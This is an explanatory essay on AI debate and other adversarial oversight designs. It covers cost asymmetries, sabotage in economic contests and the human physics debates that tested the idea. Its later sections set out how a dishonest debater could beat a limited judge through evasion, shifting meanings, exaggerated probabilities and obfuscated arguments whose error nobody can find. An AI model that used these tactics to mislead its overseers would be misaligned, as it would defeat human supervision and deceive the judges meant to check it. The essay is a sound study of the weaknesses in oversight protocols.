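# When damage is cheaper than improvement: what happens to safety designs that rely on opposed parties

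## How opposed parties are meant to keep a system safe

An adversarial safety design relies on parties with opposed goals to expose or cancel each other's harmful actions. In court, for example, each side's lawyer has a reason to look for flaws in the other side's case, and the judge only has to follow the exchange. Several proposals for supervising AI systems have the same structure. They are appealing because the supervisor can be less capable than the systems it supervises, since someone who could not check an answer alone may still be able to judge an argument about it.

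In AI debate, two AI models defend different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which one won. In a red-team exercise, one group (the red team) hides or exploits a weakness in a system, and another (the blue team) tries to find or block it. In software security, defenders try to find and repair flaws before attackers use them. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and traders with good information profit by trading against anyone who pushes the price too high or too low.

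In any of these contests, the builder is the party whose success improves the outcome, such as the honest debater, the defender or the informed trader. The degrader is the party whose success makes the outcome worse, by destroying, confusing or hiding. A critic who refutes a false answer is therefore a builder, even if the work looks destructive.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the debate design while at OpenAI. Two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge names the winner. In one example, the agents debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks.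 The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents have chosen because each thinks it decisive, not every consideration for and against the two places.

### The assumption behind the designs

For such a contest to protect the outcome, either the two sides' efforts must roughly cancel or the truthful side must have an edge. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on an edge, claiming that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Cancellation can be enough when the aim is to keep something as it is, such as a price already close to the truth. But when a judge has to choose between a true answer and a false one, and the two advocates are evenly matched, the judge is as likely to choose wrongly as rightly.

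Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made the same point about political argument in Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. Alexander calls violence a symmetric weapon, because bad people punch as hard as good people do. Film is also symmetric, because a health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. Anyone who fights only with symmetric weapons wins about half the time, by luck. An asymmetric weapon works better for those who are right. Alexander's example is logical debate, in which the side with the truth can bring stronger evidence.

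Alexander claimed this advantage only for "ideal conditions", which may never occur. These include two people who are both open to persuasion and no audience cheering them on to score points. AI debate deliberately drops both conditions, because each debater tries to win and a judge picks the winner. Alexander's argument therefore does not apply to AI debate as it stands, and any advantage the truth has there must come from the rules and the judge.

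Davis Kingsley replied on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, that an asymmetric weapon need not favour the right side. (The forum's reference page, *Asymmetric Weapons*, gives both positions.) Kingsley observed that shouting favours the loud and television advertising favours whoever has more money. People also tend to steer a dispute towards the kind of contest they expect to win. The objection seems right, so the designer of a contest has to show which side the asymmetry favours.

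### Three kinds of cost asymmetry

A cost asymmetry exists when worsening an outcome by some amount costs more or less than improving or restoring it by the same amount. It can arise in at least three ways.

Suppose that one hour of sabotage undoes ten hours of work. If a builder and a degrader have forty hours each, the degrader can undo four hundred hours of work while the builder can do only forty, so the builder needs ten times the degrader's hours to stay level. More generally, the two efforts cancel only when the ratio of the builder's budget to the degrader's equals the ratio of the effort needed to do a piece of work to the effort needed to undo it. Putting two parties in opposition does not ensure this. Security researchers study the same comparison as the offence-defence balance. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example involving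 theft. A laboratory can copy a neural network by using off-the-shelf equipment to measure the physical signals of the hardware that runs it, while protecting the network may require redesigning that hardware.

In Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), Alexander had second thoughts about debate because it can be easier to confuse an audience than to clarify an issue. His small example was the pay of American politicians. Raising every member of Congress and cabinet secretary to $1 million a year would cost about $2 per person, and slightly better decisions on trillion-dollar questions would repay it many times over. Making that case takes a paragraph, but an opponent needs only a sentence to reply that single mothers are starving while someone wants to enrich millionaires. Unless audiences become more patient, more debate of this kind could lead people further from the truth.

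In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) model the problem mathematically. Their debaters take turns revealing facts about the world and never lie. The judge draws correct inferences from each fact but will hear only a fixed number of them. Kovařík and Carey then add to the question an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely remedy. If nobody mentions either, the judge's estimate stays the same. When the degrader reveals that the problem is real, the estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal that the remedy is real too. In a harsher version, the remedy has several parts, so the honest debater needs several turns to answer a single statement by the degrader.

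For example, suppose each debater has 20 turns, the honest case consists of five facts that take one turn each, and each distraction takes four turns to clear up. Four distractions then use 16 of the honest debater's turns and leave four for a case that needs five, even though every statement in the exchange is true.

**One flaw makes a conjunctive claim false**, because the claim holds only if every part of it holds. Similarly, suppose a machine has 100 parts, each 99% reliable, and runs only if all of them work. If the parts fail independently, the chance that all 100 work is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 10 parts the chance is about 90%, and with 69 it is about 50%. To make the 100-part machine 99% reliable, the builder must cut each part's failure rate from one in 100 to about one in 10,000. If every failure instead had a single common cause, the machine would already be 99% reliable.

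The same calculation applies to an argument with 100 steps or software with 100 entry points. It shows only how often a flaw exists. To win, the degrader must also find the flaw, which may take a lot of effort.

This asymmetry does not always favour the degrader. Kovařík and Carey consider the question of whether K features are all present. If they are, the honest debater has to reveal all K, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. If one is missing, the honest debater wins by pointing to it. The side that denies a conjunctive claim has the advantage, and sometimes that is the honest side.

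In AI security research, the defender usually makes the conjunctive claim. Zhang observes that claims for a defence are "implicitly universal", whereas claims for an attack "need only be existential". A defence has to hold across many models and many adaptations by the attacker, while an attack has to work only once. Zhang classified the papers cited by 16 reviews of the field and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a further set of surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1. Publication counts are only a loose guide to the resources each side needs. Among the papers in the 16 reviews, the ratio was 2.10 to 1 in security conferences and journals but only 1.12 to 1 in AI venues, which suggests that editors' tastes account for part of the gap. Companies also have reasons to keep their defences private, so some defence work may go unpublished.

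### Guarantees, completeness and soundness

A guarantee is a proved statement that a design gives the right result under stated assumptions. For a contest over claims, the guarantee has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means a true claim wins if it is defended honestly, and soundness means a false claim loses no matter how its defender argues.

Irving and colleagues illustrate completeness and soundness with a debate about prime numbers. Alice states how many primes lie below some large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. This takes about 30 steps for a range of about a billion numbers. If Alice told the truth, Bob has no false half to name,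 which gives completeness. If she lied, there is a false half at every step, so Bob can keep naming it until they reach a number the judge can test, which gives soundness.

They prove a general version of this result for a very large class of problems, those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge only needs to do quick calculations, but the proof assumes that each debater always finds the best available move. In the prime example, Bob has to know which half Alice miscounted, which takes an enormous amount of computation if the range is large enough. If the honest side can't compute the moves the proof depends on, the guarantee offers no protection, even though it is still true.

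In Kovařík and Carey's model, the guarantee that debate finds the truth can fail abruptly. If each debater has N turns and the answer depends on at most N facts, the debate finds the truth, because either debater can reveal every fact alone. If the answer depends on N + 1 facts, the worst-case error is as large as the model allows. For a conjunctive claim with N + 1 parts, completeness fails because an honest defender of a true claim runs out of turns with one part unproved, but soundness holds because an honest critic of a false claim still needs only one turn.

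### Why an equilibrium is not a balance

Debate is a constant-sum game, a contest in which whatever one side gains the other loses. An equilibrium of such a game is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, Paarporn and Marden (2026) review a family of these games in which two players divide limited resources among several points, and whoever commits more to a point wins it. They draw on John von Neumann's theorem that each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a two-player constant-sum game. The two players' payoffs can still be very unequal, depending on the rules.

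If each point counts separately and the budgets are equal, each side can expect half of the total. Now change only the rule for winning, so that the defender must hold every point and the attacker needs just one. For a defender with budget X, an attacker with budget Y and n points, the defender's chance of success at equilibrium is X/(2nY) when X is less than nY, and 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise. With equal budgets and 100 points, that is one in 200. The formula gives these figures for better-funded defenders:

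| Defender's budget, as a multiple of the attacker's | Defender's chance of holding all 100 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 500 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The strategies behind the 0.5% look strange, but neither side can do better by changing its own. The model requires each side to keep to its budget only on average, so a player may use less on some occasions and more on others. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) gives the general form of such strategies, from which this case can be worked out. The attacker picks one point at random and commits a random amount to it, between nothing and twice the average budget. The defender leaves all 100 points undefended 99 times out of 100. The other time, it covers every point equally, at a level drawn from the same range as the attacker's, and has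 an even chance of winning, which gives the 0.5% overall. Spreading the budget evenly every time would be worse for the defender, because an attacker who expected a hundredth of the budget on each point could put slightly more than that on one of them and always win.

The imbalance comes entirely from the rule for winning, which a designer can sometimes reverse. If the defender keeps 100 copies of something and needs only one to survive, the attacker has to destroy all 100, and the same formula with the roles exchanged gives the defender 99.5%.

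Irving and colleagues hope that training AI debaters through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself, will settle near an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, neither debater can find a better strategy, but that could be true even if the dishonest one nearly always won. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order of speaking as a simple check. If that changes the debaters' rewards by much, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The check can miss failures, though. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of features is present, and there are more features than either debater can reveal alone. As long as one feature stays hidden, the judge considers odd and even equally likely, so the best answer for both debaters is "one half". That answer is wrong, but reversing the order of speaking doesn't change it.

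## Contests in which sabotaging a rival is cheaper than working

In the attack-and-defence games above, one player only builds and the other only degrades. In many contests, each side can both improve its own work and damage its rival's. Economists call this damage sabotage. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic research, gives an example from the 1890s. John H. Patterson, the owner of the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen who, instead of selling, followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and persuaded customers to cancel the orders they had just placed.

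The theory began when Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked why a vice-president's salary may triple on promotion to president, when the person's skills cannot have tripled that day. They answered that the president's salary is a prize, and the hope of winning it makes everyone lower down work harder. They show that if workers don't mind risk, a well-chosen prize produces the same effort as paying each worker by output. With a prize, the employer only has to know which worker did better, not how much each one produced. AI debate saves the judge work in the same way, because the judge only has to decide which debater did better.

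In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers cannot affect one another's output. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) considered workers who can, and concluded that firms that pay workers based on how they compare with one another should narrow the pay gap between winners and losers.

### A model of effort and sabotage

Suppose two equally able contestants compete for a prize, and the winner gets W more than the loser. Each contestant's output is their own effort, minus the rival's sabotage, plus luck, and the higher output wins. An amount of effort e costs e²/2, and an amount of sabotage s costs s²/(2k), so each further unit of either costs more than the last. The cost ratio, k, is how many times as much a given amount of effort costs as the same amount of sabotage.

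The first contestant wins if e₁ − s₂ + luck₁ > e₂ − s₁ + luck₂, which can be rearranged as (e₁ + s₁) − (e₂ + s₂) > luck₂ − luck₁. The first contestant's effort, e₁, and sabotage, s₁, enter only as a sum, so one more unit of either raises the chance of winning by the same amount, g. If g is 0.01, the increase is one percentage point. The more luck matters, the smaller g is.

One more unit of effort therefore brings an expected gain of gW and costs e, the slope of e²/2. A contestant adds effort until the cost equals the gain, so e = gW, which is Lazear and Rosen's result. One more unit of sabotage also brings gW but costs s/k, so s = kgW. Both contestants reason the same way, so each has an average output of e − s = (1 − k)gW.

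With g at 0.01 and a prize gap of 1,000, gW is 10, and the model gives these figures per contestant:

| Cost ratio k | Effort | Sabotage | Net output | Net output if the prize gap doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | −10 | −20 |

When k is above 1, a bigger prize lowers total output. An observer could not detect this from the contestants' effort or the contest's result, because the contestants work equally hard in all three rows and each wins half the time.

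The model also implies a best size for the prize gap. If a unit of output is worth v, the surplus per head after subtracting the contestants' costs of work and sabotage is (1 − k)gWv − (1 + k)(gW)²/2, which is largest when gW = v(1 − k)/(1 + k). Without sabotage, k is 0 and the best prize gap makes gW equal to v. When k is 0.5, the best gap is a third of that size and the surplus is a sixth as large. When k is 1 or more, the best gap is zero, so it is better not to hold a contest.

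Adding contestants can make the problem worse. If each act of sabotage hits every rival, each of n contestants is sabotaged by n − 1 others, and net output per contestant becomes (1 − (n − 1)k)gW. With three contestants, a bigger prize lowers output if k exceeds one half.

### Evidence from laboratories, offices and football

Saboteurs usually hide what they do, so field data are scarce. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) tested the three-contestant model on 336 students, most of whom played a version that allowed sabotage. One student in each group of four acted as the employer and set the prizes, and the other three chose how much effort and sabotage to use over 30 rounds, for real money. The cost formulas put k at 2/7, below one half, so under the model a bigger prize should still have raised output.

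A larger prize gap did raise output, but by much less than the model predicts. For each unit added to the gap, effort rose by 0.110 (the model predicts 0.292), sabotage by 0.041 (0.083) and output by 0.030 (0.125). The students fell further short of the prediction in effort than in sabotage. Sabotage rose 0.37 units for every unit of effort, and at 0.5 the larger gap would not have raised output at all. The employers seem to have noticed the problem, since they chose a contest about 85% of the time when sabotage was impossible and 59% of the time when it was possible.

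In that experiment sabotage destroys output. Office sabotage often means disparaging a colleague's work, which leaves the work itself intact. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) studied this kind in *Tournaments and Office Politics*. They had 160 students prepare letters and hand-address the envelopes for 30 minutes, in sessions of eight. Some earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others earned the same plus a $25 bonus for the best producer in the session, whom a supervisor identified. In another group, pay and the bonus also depended on how the other participants counted and rated each person's work. A US Postal Service letter carrier independently counted and graded everything.

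| Pay scheme | Envelopes per person | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by the other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per envelope | 13.65 | 11.12 | 11.74 |
| With bonus, supervisor decides | 14.78 | 12.29 | 11.34 |
| With bonus, other participants' ratings count | 12.30 | 9.63 | 7.60 |

The bonus raised output when only the supervisor's rating counted. When the students' own ratings counted, they rated one another about a fifth below the letter carrier's figure, and real output fell below its level under simple piece rates. The students made fewer and worse envelopes, though nobody destroyed any.

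The simple model doesn't predict this, because effort in that model equals gW however easy sabotage becomes. The ratings suggest that the model leaves out an effect of sabotage on g. Participants undercounted most when the other person had produced more than they had, typically reporting a lead of four envelopes as three. Extra work therefore did less for a student's chance of winning, which in the model means a lower g.

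Carpenter and colleagues attribute the fall in output to the students' expectations. Only 60% of the students in the last group expected an honest count, compared with 89% of all participants, and the fall disappears when the analysis controls for expectations. But the students answered that question at the end of the session, after rating one another, and marking others down may have made some of them suspicious. The evidence for this explanation is therefore weaker than the evidence for the fall itself.

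Garicano and Palacios-Huerta studied sabotage outside the laboratory, in Spanish football. In 1995 the Spanish league raised the reward for a win from two points to three and left a draw at one, hoping for more attacking play. Their paper, *Sabotage in Tournaments* (the same main title as Harbring and Irlenbusch's), compared how teams' play changed in the league with how it changed for the same teams in a competition whose rewards had stayed the same. This removes any trend that affected a team in both competitions. They used the number of forwards and shots on goal to measure productive effort, and the number of defenders and yellow cards to measure sabotage. Both kinds of effort rose, and the number of goals did not change.

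In contrast, *Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting* (2010) used data from 35 countries over 30 years and found that the three-point rule increased the expected number of goals and reduced the share of draws. A benefit is plausible partly because the rule also changed the total number of points available. A match used to distribute two points whatever the result, but now it distributes three if a team wins and two if the match is drawn, so two level teams both have a reason to take risks. A leading team, however, now loses two points instead of one if it concedes an equaliser. Chowdhury and Gürtler report a comparison of the Spanish seasons before and after the change, in which leading teams became more likely to have a player sent off. Football is therefore better evidence that higher stakes increase sabotage than that sabotage cancels the benefit.

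### What the remedies cost

Lazear's remedy, a smaller prize gap, reduces sabotage and effort in the same proportion. Even removing the gap may not end sabotage. Students in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment chose an average of 5.7 units of sabotage under fixed wages, when it could not earn them anything. In another experiment that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, participants on fixed pay who could see their rank spent money to spoil one another's results. Equal pay can still be worthwhile in some teams. Bose, Pal and Sappington (2010) show in *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* that committing to pay all members identically removes one motive for sabotage, the hope of getting the owner to adopt a more favourable pay scheme.

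An absolute standard removes the motive for sabotage more directly. If everyone whose output passes a fixed mark gets the prize, no one gains by damaging a colleague's work. Lazear and Rosen show that a suitable mark gives the same incentive to work as competing with a rival. But the employer must then measure each worker's output rather than just rank the workers, and avoiding that was a main reason for holding a contest. A fixed mark also exposes workers to shared bad luck. If the task is harder than expected, everyone may miss the mark, while a ranking would be unaffected. Firms can reduce the motive by considering outside candidates for a promotion, since employees can't sabotage people who work elsewhere.

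Monitoring reduces sabotage without reducing effort. If inspectors and fines add an expected penalty of p to each unit of sabotage, contestants choose s = k(gW − p), while effort stays at gW. In the row of the table where k is 2, a penalty of 6 cuts sabotage from 20 to 8 and raises net output from −10 to 2. But the penalty has to grow with the prize, because sabotage stops completely only when p reaches gW.

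In their survey, Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a study of the 2007 and 2009 judo world championships. Between the two events, a rule change let each fighter illegally break an opponent's attack once without a penalty, and such fouls became more common. Most workplaces, unlike judo matches, have no referees watching every move, so catching saboteurs there can be expensive. As a rough indication of the cost of protection, the survey cites a finding that American firms spent 8% to 24% of their computing budgets on data security.

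Harbring and Irlenbusch tried two cheaper measures. In their original experiment, the instructions used neutral words and sabotage averaged 9.5 units. When the instructions referred to employers, employees and "sabotage", the average was 7.1. The statistical evidence for that difference is fairly weak, and because the other labels changed too, the word "sabotage" may not explain all of it. Letting the four players exchange messages had a larger effect, with sabotage averaging 4.4 and output rising from 15.4 to 34.7. The groups achieved this largely by agreeing on high fixed wages, which meant giving up the contest, and the effects on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round. In a safety design, such an agreement would be collusion between parties who are supposed to check each other.

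Contestants may also deter sabotage by retaliating, provided they know who sabotaged them and will meet that rival again. Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) found that participants who faced the same opponent repeatedly chose sabotage less often, but sabotaged more heavily when they did. They also performed worse than participants who changed opponents, because the weaker participants in fixed pairs worked less. Chowdhury and Gürtler warn that retaliation can escalate if its victim can retaliate in turn.

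With three or more contestants, saboteurs often single out the strongest, so talented people may stay away or hold back early to avoid becoming targets. In one experiment covered by the survey, participants worked harder in the early rounds when the interim standings were kept secret. But secrecy also withholds feedback, which can improve performance. Adding contestants should discourage sabotage that hits one rival at a time, because the saboteur bears the whole burden and shares the benefit with the other contestants. There is little evidence on whether it does, and this effect can't arise in a contest between two parties, where nobody else shares the benefit.

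Making the contestants more equal can increase sabotage. In the model, g is normally largest when the two sides are evenly matched, so levelling them strengthens the incentives for both effort and sabotage. In some British horse races, officials make the better horses carry extra weight to even out the field, and a study in the survey found that jockeys in these races were more likely to obstruct or bump their rivals.

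Sabotage can be beneficial. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that exposing a politician's lie damages a rival but helps the voters. But a contest that rewards beating a rival rewards damage as much as quality, whether or not the rival's work deserved the damage. This is true of AI debate because the two debaters' rewards sum to a constant, so a debater gains as much by discrediting a true answer as by exposing a false one. Which of these the reward encourages more depends on which is easier.

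## Debates between people, and false arguments whose error could not be found

AI debate depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

Unlike lawyers in court, the two AI agents choose which answer to defend, and they may choose the same one. The judge picks the agent that said the most useful true thing. If lying usually loses, training should teach both agents to tell the truth. The debates are necessary only during training, and afterwards users can take an agent's answer without a debate.

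### What a limited judge can settle

If the judge can do only quick calculations and has no help, it can answer only questions that are easy to work out. If an agent may present a solution, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a sudoku. If a second agent may then attack the solution, the judge can settle whether some proposal has no good objection to it. Each further turn adds another layer, such as a reply to the objection.

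If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, a class called PSPACE. The prime-counting example is one case of this result. Another is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of moves is limited. Even with two options at each of 100 moves, there are about 10^30 possible games. The judge needs to watch only one of them, check that the players followed the rules and count the score, because a perfect player who can force a win will do so.

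The proof relies on perfect play, so it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from six random pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. An honest debater and a liar, who could both see the whole image, each named a digit and then took turns revealing three pixels each to the judge. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels in total instead of six, the judge alone was right 48.2% of the time, and the honest debater won on 85.2% of the images. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and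 59.7% with four.

In this game the debaters had all the information the judge lacked, and neither could lie about a pixel. The results are therefore weak evidence about questions that are hard for the debaters themselves.

### Physics debates between people

In 2018, computers could not hold an open-ended debate in ordinary language, so researchers at OpenAI studied the design with people. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiments they ran there in the second half of 2019. The debaters, who understood a physics problem, stood in for capable AI systems, and the judges, who found it confusing, stood in for human supervisors. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

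They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but easily mislead. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (The level stays the same. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into exactly that much, while the air weighs almost nothing.)

At first the debaters exchanged free-form messages of up to 350 characters. Online workers made poor judges because they rushed. But the debates remained unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on the task and could question the debaters. The team then gave up statistical comparisons and looked for dishonest tactics that worked, adding a rule against each one. Their results therefore show which tactics can succeed, but not how often.

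**Evasion was the most basic tactic.** In a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice's density were uneven. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. The researchers responded by dividing debates into rounds. In each round, both sides support their answers with a few short claims and object to each other's claims. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round. This repeats until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to decide, and whoever wins that last round wins the debate.

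Structured rounds made it more important to state each claim precisely, which is hard in 250 characters. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. If "its" refers to the ice alone, the displacement increases, but this does not make the water spill. If "its" refers to the ice and the trapped air together, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement does not increase. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

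Cross-examination is meant to stop a debater from changing what a statement means when it is attacked. A debater may question copies of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. These copies have no information about which step is now under attack, so they cannot choose the convenient meaning. If they all give the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that fails under it, and if they give different meanings, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so human debaters could instead go back to the earlier statement and replay the debate from there. In theory, cross-examination extends the guarantee beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may be far too long for anyone to write out.

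*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes another problem. When chance decided which debater chose the next topic, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, so the debate never reached a claim simple enough to judge. Barnes and Christiano therefore introduced recursion payments, which require a debater to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If neither debater is willing to do so, the debate ends.

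The other problem was that debaters could win by exaggerating probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives debaters their best average score when they state the probability they believe. It compares the logarithms of the two probabilities. The exaggerator gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points, when the claim is true, and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 points, when it is false. Over 100 such claims, the exaggerator loses about 8.6 points overall.

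### An error that neither side can find

These rules do not help an honest debater who knows that an argument is wrong but cannot tell where. Barnes met this problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one pipe than from another. The honest side had good reason to think that, without friction, the distances were equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted water farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake, even though the honest side knew everything the dishonest side knew.

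Barnes and Christiano use the term "obfuscated argument" for a false argument that both debaters know is wrong somewhere, but whose error neither can find with reasonable effort. This does not hurt the dishonest debater, because only the honest debater has to find the error. Cross-examination also fails, because the dishonest debater cannot reveal where the error is without knowing it.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. It is the product of two secret prime numbers. According to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026), nobody had factored it by 1 December 2026, and the longest challenge numbers factored by then had 270 digits.

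The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater can prove that it does without finding one. For example, if p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14 by 15 leaves 4, which proves that 15 is not prime without revealing its factors, 3 and 5. For RSA-2048, the honest debater runs a test of this kind and proves that the test never classifies a prime as composite (having smaller prime factors).

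The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would have no prime factors, so at least one is false. Taken literally, this version makes it easy to identify a false claim, because one of the two prime factors is below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is above it. If X is less than the square root, there must be a factor above X, and if X is greater, there must be a factor below X.

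The dishonest debater can close this gap by considering only the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, which is enough because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. RSA-2048 has exactly one such factor, so exactly one of the two claims is false. The dishonest debater chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be above or below X.

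To name the false claim, the honest debater has to know which part of the range contains the factor. Anyone who could reliably do this could factor RSA-2048 by repeatedly halving the range. The square root of RSA-2048 is less than 2^1024, so at most 1,024 correct answers would narrow the range to the factor itself. Bob faces the same kind of choice at every step of the prime-counting debate.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives a version in which the dishonest debater divides the range into many intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater can then only check every interval, so debate no longer reduces the work as intended.

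Barnes and Christiano also show how to build such an argument for any false statement F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that both sides think is about 50% likely to be true, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true, but neither side knows which. When the honest debater attacks a claim, the dishonest debater defends it in the same way, with two new claims built from another uncertain statement. One of the new claims is false if the attacked claim was false, but if it was true, both new claims are true and the honest debater can no longer find the error.

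| Rounds | Claims the dishonest debater has to make | Possible final claims | Chance of reaching the false one by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 6% |
| 7 | 14 | 128 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 0.1% |

Each round costs the dishonest debater two more claims and halves the honest debater's chance of success.

For questions in ordinary language, Barnes and Christiano suggest that the dishonest debater choose a related claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and is about equally likely to be true or false if that answer is wrong. The claim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. After doing this many times, the dishonest debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough plausible falsehoods to defend the wrong answer easily. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics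 question they had been studying. Irving and others had raised the general problem years before, but these debates showed that people could create it in ordinary language.

The evidence that nobody could find the errors is limited, because the team had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts. Obfuscated arguments were also not a significant problem in the later human debates reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Those debaters could quote evidence for their claims, which may have made errors easier to expose. Harder questions might also give a different result.

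### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

An honest argument can look almost the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. Suppose each ends in 1,024 small claims, all of them true in the honest argument and all but one true in the obfuscated argument. In both debates, one side says the argument is sound and the other says it contains an error but cannot say where. A judge who checks one claim of the obfuscated argument at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error, and needs 512 checks for an even chance. Barnes and Christiano point out that if this much checking is feasible, there is no need for a debate, because the debaters could write out their whole proofs and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step.

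A fixed rule for such cases would give up either soundness or completeness. If the judge accepts any argument in which the opponent cannot find an error, soundness fails because obfuscated arguments win. Rejecting a long argument whenever the opponent says it must contain an error somewhere would make honest long arguments lose, so completeness fails.

The judge could instead try to decide which debater is more accurate about a single step, but the differences are very small. Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of an honest argument for one physics question, and it had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. The widest disagreement at the final claims was over one that the honest debater was almost 100% sure of and the dishonest debater put at 96%. Such a difference matters to the whole argument. If 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that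 all of them are right is 29%, compared with 97% if each step has a 99.9% chance.

The judge has to be extremely confident to reward the honest debater at a single step. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest one gives it 96%. Under the scoring rule, the honest debater scores ln(0.999/0.96), or about 0.04 points, more than the other if the claim is true, and ln(0.04/0.001), or about 3.7 points, less if it is false. The honest debater therefore scores higher on average only if the judge is more than 3.7/3.74, or about 98.9%, sure that the claim is true, so a judge who is 97% sure of a true claim would reward the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident, which they considered probably unreasonable.

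They do not think the RSA-2048 example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is therefore good evidence that there is none, while failing to find a factor is hardly any evidence that none exists. The judge could then learn to distrust arguments that depend on nobody finding a factor.

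Honest and obfuscated physics arguments are harder to separate in this way. Obfuscated arguments are long, and a single error can invalidate them, but the same was true of many honest ones. An obfuscated argument also differs from the reasoning that would lead someone to an answer, but so does an honest argument when an expert who relied on intuition has to replace it with explicit steps for the judge. The expert may sense that an opponent's approach is needlessly messy, but that sense is hard to justify to a layperson if it comes from having solved many similar problems.

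### How much of the guarantee survives

The PSPACE result still holds, because debaters with unlimited computing power would factor RSA-2048 and name the false claim. For debaters with limited power, Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust roughly the conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own computing power. If the debaters can do only quick calculations, the guarantee shrinks from PSPACE, or from NEXP with cross-examination, to MA, the class of problems that have a proof short enough to write out in full and that can be checked quickly with a small chance of error.

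Barnes and Christiano had no remedy. Later protocols, such as the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), avoid the problem for some kinds of argument.

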